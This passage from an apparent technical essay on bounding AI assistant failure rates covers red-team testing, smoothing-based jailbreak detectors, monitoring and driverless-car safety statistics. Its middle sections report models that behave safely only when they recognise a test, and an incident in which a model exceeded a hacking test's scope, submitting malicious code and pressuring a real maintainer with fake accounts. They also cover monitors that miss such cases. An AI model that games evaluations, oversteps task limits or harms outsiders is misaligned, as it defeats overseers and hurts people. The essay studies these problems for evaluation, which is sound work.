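| Qwen2.5-7B | yes | 99.8% | 30.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | no | 99.4% | 32.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | no | 95.9% | 49.6% |
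| Gemma3-4B | no | 14.4% | 50.6% |

Every model exceeded the permitted 20%, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. The two excesses of about 30 points came from models that had not earned a certificate even on ARC, so they are weak evidence of how certificates transfer. The two certified models exceeded the limit by 1.3 and 10.8 points. Neither transfer rule would have helped, because the question sets barely overlap, which makes B infinite and t close to 100%. When Shen certified the models on TruthfulQA itself, the larger Qwen model passed but could answer only 44% of the questions, and the smaller one didn't pass.

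A less drastic change can also cause a system to exceed its risk limit. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) presented test questions in unfavourable orders, such as easy ones before hard ones, to systems whose thresholds came from a fixed calibration set. Learn then Test exceeded a 20% limit in all ten runs on reordered medical exam questions. A related method reached 14.6% on one ordering of school mathematics problems, where the limit was 5%. A method that updated its threshold as results came in stayed within its limit in every run of all 16 settings.

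### People who search for failures

The changes to D′ considered so far are unrelated to the assistant's weaknesses, but a hostile user looks for prompts on which r(x) is high. The rarity of those prompts under D therefore offers little protection. Forecasts of the worst prompt in a larger sample don't cover this case either, because they assume the new prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

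Suppose 1% of deployed traffic comes from hostile users, whose prompts succeed at a rate h, and the other 99% follows D. Then

p′ = 0.99p + 0.01h.

With p = 0.1% and h = 20%, p′ is about 0.3%. If every attack succeeds, p′ rises to 1.1%, and at a million prompts a day, ordinary users would receive about 990 dangerous answers a day and hostile users 10,000. Even if p were zero, at least 90% of attacks would have to fail to keep p′ at or below 0.1%.

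The developer can test hostile prompts separately. If 299 random attacks from a red team (testers who try to break the system) all fail, then h is at most 1% for attacks of that kind, and p′ is at most 0.11%. By the union bound, the two limits together have 90% confidence. But attackers change their methods once they see what the release version blocks, so h can rise even if the assistant doesn't change.

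*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that defences on three open models mostly held against ready-made attacks, but their robustness fell to nearly 0% when the attacker could optimise against the complete defended system.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a limit that holds for every input within a set distance of a given one, so it doesn't matter how an attacker chooses among them. Chen and colleagues apply it to a detector that labels prompts as harmful or safe. The version that is easiest to follow works like this:

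1. Make many noisy copies of a prompt by masking each token with probability β, and have another model fill in the gaps.
2. Run the detector on the copies. Let g be the probability that it flags a copy as harmful.
3. Block the prompt if g is at least a threshold τ.

Suppose an attacker replaces d tokens of a harmful prompt. With probability βᵈ, the noise masks all d positions, and nothing then distinguishes the altered prompt from the original. The total variation distance between their noisy copies is therefore 1 − βᵈ, and by the total-variation rule,

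g(altered prompt) ≥ g(original prompt) − (1 − βᵈ).

If this lower limit is at least τ, the system blocks every altered prompt with up to d replaced tokens. For a prompt of 15 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, two replacements allow more than 250 billion variants.

The tester has to estimate g by sampling, and g must be very close to 1. With β = 0.1 and d = 2, βᵈ is 0.01, so there is no guarantee unless g is above 99%. Chen and colleagues used a million noisy copies of each of 50 harmful prompts and took the 99% Clopper–Pearson lower limit on g. The full set of experiments took about two weeks on eight Nvidia H800 processors. Using 10,000 copies instead lowered the average certified distance for the masking version only from 1.64 tokens to 1.39.

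With GPT-4o as the detector and noise that swaps tokens at random instead of masking them, the average certified distance was 2.02 replaced tokens. Three open models averaged between 1.0 and 1.9. There is little room for improvement on such short requests, because removing about three key tokens is enough on average to make one harmless, according to the researchers' annotation. The certificate does not cover insertions or deletions, and many jailbreaks work by adding text. In a separate setting with padding after the prompt, the certificate covered about six replacements within a fixed region, whereas the attacks in the same work added 20 tokens.

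The results also depend on a low threshold, τ = 0.000046, which blocks a prompt if about one noisy copy in 22,000 looks harmful. Applying this rule exactly in deployment would take tens of thousands of detector runs per prompt. At τ = 0.1, the certified distance falls to zero. Chen and colleagues chose τ by checking harmless prompts, but they did not independently estimate how often it would block harmless traffic. The 99% confidence applies to each prompt's certificate separately, and a union bound guarantees only 50% confidence that all 50 certificates hold.

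### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Suppose the assistant never gives a dangerous dose when it recognises a test, but does so on 1% of prompts in ordinary use. If it recognises every test prompt, 3 million tests will produce no violations and an upper limit of one in a million on the violation rate. That limit holds for test prompts, but the rate in ordinary use is 10,000 times higher. This assistant and a safe one are both certain to pass every test, so the likelihood ratio is 1 at every sample size and the results can't change the odds that the assistant is safe.

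If the assistant recognises a share s of test prompts, and is equally likely to recognise a prompt whether or not it would fail on it, the violation rate in the test is (1 − s)p′. Dividing the limit by 1 − s corrects for this. For the 3,000 clean prompts, s = 0.9 gives a limit of 1.0% and s = 0.99 gives 10%. The correction needs an upper limit on s, which the model's written reasoning doesn't provide, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

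The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) faced this problem in an investigation it published in October 2026. AISI (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked real people in July during a test of its hacking ability. The model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

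*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports results from eight models on 100 simulated hacking exercises, which were built to find out how common such behaviour is. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
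| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as intended) in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better aligned or just better at recognising the test. If each exercise counts as one trial, no attacks in 100 exercises would put an upper limit of 3.0% on Opus 5.5's attack rate, but only for exercises that the model can recognise as tests as readily as these.

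Recognizing a test can also raise the measured failure rate. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and a model that believes nobody can be hurt may attack more readily than it would in a real network. GPT-5.5 made no attacks, but its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task, so it might attack in exercises where doing so is easier.

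The investigation also shows how far a model's answers to questions can differ from its behaviour during a task. The researchers replayed the July incident in simulation and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. With more than about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. Safe answers to direct questions would therefore be weak evidence of how any of these models would behave as agents.

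### Live traffic, monitoring and recertification

Drawing test prompts from real traffic, as in the developer's example and OpenAI's audits, keeps D close to current use and gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested than artificial prompts do. But this traffic can't include requests that people will make only because the new version has new abilities, or attacks that they will design against that version. For agents, the tester also has to simulate websites and other tools, and the model may recognize from the simulation that it is being tested.

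After release, the developer can sample directly from D′ by monitoring live answers. If the developer grades 3,000 random live answers and finds no violations, the 0.10% limit applies to deployed traffic in that period without any transfer rule. However, any violations that monitoring finds have already reached users, and small changes take time to detect. At 3,000 graded answers a day, it takes about five days to reliably distinguish a p′ of 0.2% from one of 0.1%. In *Available Guardrails*, a monitor with 2,000 checks detected a 2.5% change in outcomes only 11.3% of the time.

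Automatic alarms that need no graded answers are faster, but each misses some changes. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) studied streams in which the mix of correct verdicts changed. Every detector based on the model's confidence or on numerical representations of the inputs missed the change. A simple test of how often the model gave each verdict caught it in 95% to 99% of streams.

Monitoring can also miss failures in transcripts it doesn't cover. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts, mostly from hacking tests, which found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems but overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts, 9.2 million of which Claude reviewed, found no further cases as serious. Grader error can also cause monitoring to miss failures. Järviniemi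 and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed a similar incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* requires recalculating the limit whenever a change in deployment alters the certified distribution. If a developer wants 12 monthly certificates to all be correct with 95% confidence, each can have at most a 0.42% chance of being wrong, and each needs 5,478 test prompts without a failure to bound the failure rate at 0.1%. Systems that update continuously, like the one in *Conformal Selective Acting*, don't have to wait for the next certificate, but they need quick feedback on whether answers were right, which is easy to get for mathematics problems but expensive for medical advice.

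Each monthly certificate covers only past traffic. If traffic then shifts by a total variation distance of 2% before the next test, the limit on the current month's failure rate is again 2.1%. Traffic can shift between tests because a new jailbreak can spread among users within days.

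## What confidence level the evidence can support

The limit of 0.10% at 95% confidence depends on assumptions about the prompts, the grader and the traffic after release, any of which may be false. With enough additional tests without a failure, the developer could raise the confidence level for the same limit as close to 100% as they like, but those tests wouldn't make the assumptions more likely to hold. The evidence as a whole may therefore support less confidence than the stated level.

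### Coverage, averages and belief

The 95% describes how reliable the testing procedure is over repeated samples, not how likely this particular limit is to be correct. If the assistant's true failure rate p is 0.2%, only 0.25% of samples of 3,000 prompts will contain no failures, but all of those samples will give a limit that is too low.

A developer with a clean record would rather know the chance that this particular limit is right. Garatti and Campi (2023), in *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization*, show that in the scenario approach the data alone can't provide it. In their counterexample, a solution with a single support constraint looks very safe. But the solution has only one support constraint when nearly all the sampled cases belong to a rare type, and it then fails in almost every case of the common type. Such samples are extremely improbable, so the overall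 guarantee still holds, but a developer who gets one is badly misled about the risk.

A claim about the case at hand needs a prior, meaning beliefs held before seeing the data. Garatti and Campi prove that, in their setting, prior beliefs about the number of support constraints are enough, so the designer doesn't need a full description of how the cases arise.

The same clean record can justify very different beliefs about the assistant, depending on the mix of candidates the developer tests. If half of the candidates have p = 0.05% and half have p = 0.2%, then 98.9% of those that pass 3,000 prompts without a violation have the lower rate. In the earlier example where nine candidates in ten were just over the tolerance, two-thirds of the models that passed were unsafe. Both developers would report the same limit at the same confidence level.

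Someone who starts by considering every p from 0 to 1 equally likely would end up 95% sure that p is at most 0.1%, which matches the confidence level. But that prior implies a 50% chance that the assistant fails on more than half of all prompts, which hardly anyone would believe of a real product.

Conformal methods often give a marginal guarantee, which holds only on average over samples, as in *Conformal Policy Control*. *MiRD* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a guarantee to bound how often a fixed number of random answers to a question includes no acceptable answer. If this happens for K of N calibration questions, the bound is (K + 1)/(N + 1), which is at least as large as the true failure probability when averaged over calibration sets.

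The developer's clean record would give 1/3,001, or 0.033%, a third of the Clopper–Pearson limit, but the guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over samples. If p is 0.15%, the figure averages 0.18% over all samples, but about a third of samples give a figure below p. Hu and colleagues found their bound much tighter than Clopper–Pearson. In one setting it averaged 1.10%, while the failure rate averaged 1.07%. They compared averages over 500 random splits of the data, which is the right check for a marginal guarantee but doesn't show how often a single split gives a bound below the failure rate. Such a guarantee suits a company that will calibrate many systems and cares about their combined failure rate, but the developer has only one assistant and one sample.

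### The price of a smaller δ

At ε = 0.1%, raising confidence from 95% to 99.9999% lowers δ by a factor of 50,000 but takes only 4.6 times as many clean prompts (13,809 instead of 2,995). Raising it to 99.9999999% would take only about 20,700. Reducing the tolerance ε by a factor of 50,000, at 95% confidence, would take about 150 million clean prompts.

Almost any developer who has the resources to run the first test can therefore also report a very high confidence level. That level would accurately describe sampling error, but readers may think it describes the assistant.

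### Doubt about the argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem for catastrophic risks. When a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose the argument has one chance in 1,000 of being flawed, and the disaster has one chance in 1,000 of happening if it is. The probability that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate of one in a billion. If the disaster did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a far more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

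Flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Hospitals, where mistakes can kill, get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of drug administrations. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in roughly 11% of statistical results.

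One of their cases is a safety analysis of a particle collider at Brookhaven, which put the risk of a planet-destroying accident below two in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw. The collider had been running for five years before two researchers noticed that the analysis had wrongly treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, even though nobody would be around to observe the alternative. Correcting this flaw lowered the risk estimate further, but the experts had still missed it.

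Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. The theory behind a Clopper–Pearson bound is almost certainly correct. Most of the developer's doubt should be about the model, which consists of the assumptions that the draws are independent, the grader catches violations and D matches the traffic in use. A bug in the program that counts the flags would be a calculation error.

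Suppose the developer estimates a 2% chance that the assessment has a serious flaw and doesn't know whether the limit would be correct if it did. Over many assessments with the same degree of doubt, the limit could be wrong in all of the flawed 2% and in a fraction δ of the rest, so the guaranteed share of correct limits is 0.98 × (1 − δ).

| Error level δ | Clean prompts for ε = 0.1% | Guaranteed share of correct limits |
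|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,995 | 93.1% |
| 1% | 4,603 | 97.0% |
| 0.1% | 6,905 | 97.9% |
| One in a million | 13,809 | just under 98% |

Using more prompts cannot raise the last column above 98%. The cap would be higher if the developer knew that some flawed assessments still gave a correct limit. If half of them did, for example, it would be 99%.

These shares describe assessments before anyone looks at the results. A clean record can increase doubt about whether the test works, because a broken test also produces one. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a software fault stops the grader from flagging anything. Suppose also that the grader is otherwise perfect and the assistant has p = 0.05%. A working test then has a 22% chance of a clean record on 3,000 prompts, while a broken test always has one. The chance that the test is broken rises to 8.4% after 3,000 clean prompts and to 95% after 13,809.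 The record would be less suspicious if the developer had good reason to expect a much lower p.

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that their argument also applies to itself. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the combined estimate would be about one in 10 million, still 100 times the original. Doubt can lower a moderate risk estimate as easily as raise it, but an estimate near zero has little room to fall, so doubt mostly raises it. Likewise, doubt mostly lowers a confidence level near 100%, which has little room to rise.

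### Ways to reduce the doubt

Ord and colleagues say that when any argument might be flawed, adding a second, independent one reduces the doubt. They praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for doing this. According to the analysis, microscopic black holes would decay, any that didn't would be unable to lose their electric charge, and if both claims were wrong, the long lives of dense stars would still rule out black holes able to consume the Earth quickly.

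The developer could ask pharmacists to read a separate random sample of 3,000 answers. If the first test has a 2% chance of a serious flaw and the second has a 5% chance, the chance that both are flawed is 0.1%, provided the flaws are independent. But if both samples come from the same traffic logs, and there is a 1% chance that the logs are badly incomplete, the evidence can't support more than 99% confidence.

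Independent failures are hard to achieve even on purpose. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. Combining the versions improved reliability, but much less than it would have if they had failed independently. The teams made similar errors, and some inputs were difficult for all of them.

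Weaker assumptions also help, because they are more likely to be true. Instead of assuming that traffic won't change, the developer can apply the density-ratio rule with B = 5 and report a limit of 0.5% instead of 0.1%. The higher limit is more credible, though the rule doesn't help if a new type of prompt appears.

The most direct reply is to run a check that a flawed test would probably fail. The developer could secretly add ten known violations to the answers the grader receives. A grader that misses at least half of violations would catch all ten with a probability of at most one in 1,024. If the developer initially thought there was a 2% chance that the grader was this bad, and a sound grader would catch each violation 95% of the time, catching all ten would reduce that chance to about 0.003%. The grader could still miss violations that don't resemble the planted ones.

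Ord and colleagues also recommend independent replication and testing an argument's predictions about smaller, more common disasters. The developer could use the same sampling method and grader to predict the rate of a milder fault, such as omitting a common side effect, and compare the prediction with the rate in live traffic. OpenAI did this kind of check when it compared predicted and actual rates for GPT-5.4 and found the 21-fold underestimate.

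### Failure rates too low to test

For some systems, the required failure rate is so low that testing cannot practically establish even a 95% limit. Butler and Finelli's 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a flight-control program that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. This corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. One copy would take over a million years on average to fail, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years to produce one failure.

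Engineers can also extrapolate from how much reliability improves as they fix bugs. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli calculated that if this trend continued perfectly, the program would need 23 fixes, and finding the last bug alone would take 340,000 years.

They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but allow fast tests. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time is only 1.3 years. Testers of language models can also run many prompts at once, so computing time limits them less than it limited aircraft engineers in 1993.

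Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking how long a program will continue to work. Suppose it has run for a time t₀ without a failure, and an observer began with no information about its failure rate. With a standard way of representing that ignorance, the probability that it survives a further time t is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

This equals one half when t = t₀, so the program has even odds of surviving for as long again as its clean record. It would need a billion hours without failure to have even odds of surviving another billion. For the assistant, the formula gives even odds that the next 3,000 prompts will be clean, and 95% confidence only for about the next 158.

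Prior knowledge can justify more confidence than testing alone, but most of that confidence then comes from the prior knowledge. In one simple Bayesian model, the median time to failure after a test with no failures is the prior median plus the length of the test. An observer who wants a median of a million hours after testing for 1,000 hours must have started with a median of 999,000 hours.

A developer's track record is limited evidence that its next product will be reliable. If all n earlier products met their reliability targets, the new product resembles them, and the observer had no prior view of the success rate, the probability that the new product will meet its target is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92% after ten successes. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such evidence with testing raises confidence, but not dramatically.

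Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at this work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and deny that it set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence. They accept that cheap computing had made far more extensive simulated testing feasible. But once sampling error is small, doubts about the test equipment and the method for recognising failures matter more, and these doubts impose the same cap on confidence that the developer meets at 98%.

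Official standards have not resolved the difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level, but another part of the standard acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

If testing alone can't establish a very low failure rate, a safety case has to use prior beliefs. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every range of the failure rate p. Experts can rarely justify a prior in that much detail, and when a test finds few or no failures, those details can determine the answer.

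Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief from the assessor, such as being 90% sure that the failure rate is below some ambitious goal. Many complete priors fit that belief, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence, after testing, that the failure rate is below the required limit. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) developed an early formal treatment of this approach. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) extend it to tests that contain failures.

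Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst prior puts all its probability on two values. Let p₀ be the goal, b the prior belief that p is at most p₀, and ε a tolerance above p₀. After n clean tests, the worst case has p either exactly at the goal or just above the tolerance, so the belief that p ≤ ε is at least

b(1 − p₀)ⁿ / [b(1 − p₀)ⁿ + (1 − b)(1 − ε)ⁿ].

For the assistant, take ε = 0.1% and a goal of one violation in 100,000 prompts.

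| Prior belief that the goal is met | Belief in p ≤ 0.1% after 3,000 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed for 95% belief |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | about 5,190 |
| 50% | 95% | about 2,970 |
| 90% | 99.4% | about 755 |

A strong prior belief can reduce the required testing by three-quarters, while a weak one makes the test much longer. However many tests pass without a failure, the method never supports a limit on the failure rate below the goal, because the assessor has given no reason to believe the rate is lower than that.

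The prior belief needs its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simple safety mechanisms that engineers can verify without statistics, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop. A comparable mechanism for the assistant would be a program that checks every dose against an official table. The statistical method protects against unjustified detail in a prior, but its result is still too optimistic if a 90% belief should have been 50%. Zhao and colleagues regard the problem of justifying strong enough priors as unsolved for the very low failure rates that people want from driverless cars.

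### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a rare case where developers have collected as much evidence as these calculations require. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to prove their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

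Zhao and colleagues repeated the calculation with a conservative method that uses partial priors. An assessor who was already 90% sure that the cars were 100 times safer than people would need 69 million miles without a death, and one who was only 10% sure would need 476 million. The method requires many more miles when there are deaths. After 43 deaths, showing that the cars are 20% safer than people would take 79 billion miles even with the 90% prior, compared with 5 billion by the classical method.

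By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance in the 2016 calculation. Even if nobody had died, that distance would give slightly less than 95% confidence against the RAND benchmark. A single death would raise the distance needed for 95% confidence to about 435 million miles. The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, but Waymo's software changed over the years in which its cars drove those miles.

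The evidence is much stronger for types of crash that happen more often. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures imply about three such crashes, compared with an expected 58. An exact 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so if the benchmark is accurate, the reduction is between 85% and 99%. For crashes with any reported injury, the figures imply about 183, compared with an expected 1,024, and the interval for the reduction is 79% to 85%.

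These intervals cover only chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes. The human benchmark comes from police reports, which miss many crashes. Waymo corrects for this in its figures for all injuries but not in its figures for serious injuries, which probably makes the human drivers look safer than they were. The serious injury figures could also make Waymo look safer than it was, because Waymo leaves a crash out of that category if it can't obtain the police report in time.

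The difference is large enough to remain even if the data contain considerable errors. If Waymo's count missed half of the serious crashes and the human benchmark was twice the true figure, the corrected comparison would be six crashes against 29. The upper end of the interval for six crashes is about 13, still less than half of the corrected benchmark. Errors of this size would have erased a small advantage over human drivers, however many miles the cars had driven.

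*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crashes that driverless cars and people have, which requires no mileage figures. Its results are consistent with Waymo's reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes. Both analyses use the same federal crash reports, however, so errors in those reports could affect both. The paper also describes a 2024 study that found substantial reductions using insurance claims instead.

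The conclusion still applies only to the conditions the cars drove in. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads, and Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways. Waymo's results therefore can't show how safe the cars would be on rural roads in winter.

Waymo reports its results less carefully in its publicity than in its tables. In September 2026, it announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. The "at least" allows for crashes that injure several people, but 841 is a central estimate of the number of crashes prevented, not a lower bound. Chance variation in Waymo's own crash count alone would allow a figure of about 813, and errors in the benchmark could lower it further.

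### Reporting a bound

A reader can judge a bound only if the developer publishes enough information to recalculate it and question its assumptions. An honest report on the assistant that uses the grader tested earlier on 100 confirmed violations would contain the following.

| What to state | The developer's entry |
|---|---|
| Constraint | No dangerous dose, with the written definition that the grader applied |
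| System | The release version, including its system prompt, temperature and filters |
| Input distribution | One month's traffic, with the dates, the sampling method and any exclusions |
| Counts | No flags in 3,000 answers to 3,000 independently drawn prompts |
| Grader | Caught 80 of 100 confirmed violations |
| Limit | p ≤ 0.17%, one-sided, from Clopper–Pearson limits |
| Type of confidence | 95% coverage over repeated samples |
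| Test plan | Sample size fixed in advance, one constraint, no earlier attempts |
| Unverified assumptions | The grader catches this assistant's violations as often as the confirmed ones, and the assistant behaves the same in tests and in use |
| Doubt about the assumptions | 2%, with the reasons and the checks that could have exposed a flaw |
| Scope | Traffic like that month's, with no limit for later changes or hostile users |

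The headline limit is 0.17% instead of 0.10% because it allows for violations that the grader misses. If the developer had used a marginal guarantee or a Bayesian calculation, they would state that in the entry for the type of confidence, and for a Bayesian calculation they would also give the prior.

The developer should state δ and the doubt about the assumptions separately. Anyone can check δ from the counts and the test plan, but the 2% chance that the assumptions are wrong is a judgement, and informed people will disagree about it. With δ = 5% and that 2%, the guaranteed share of correct limits is 93.1%. A reader who thinks 10% is more realistic than 2% can use 85.5% instead of 93.1%.
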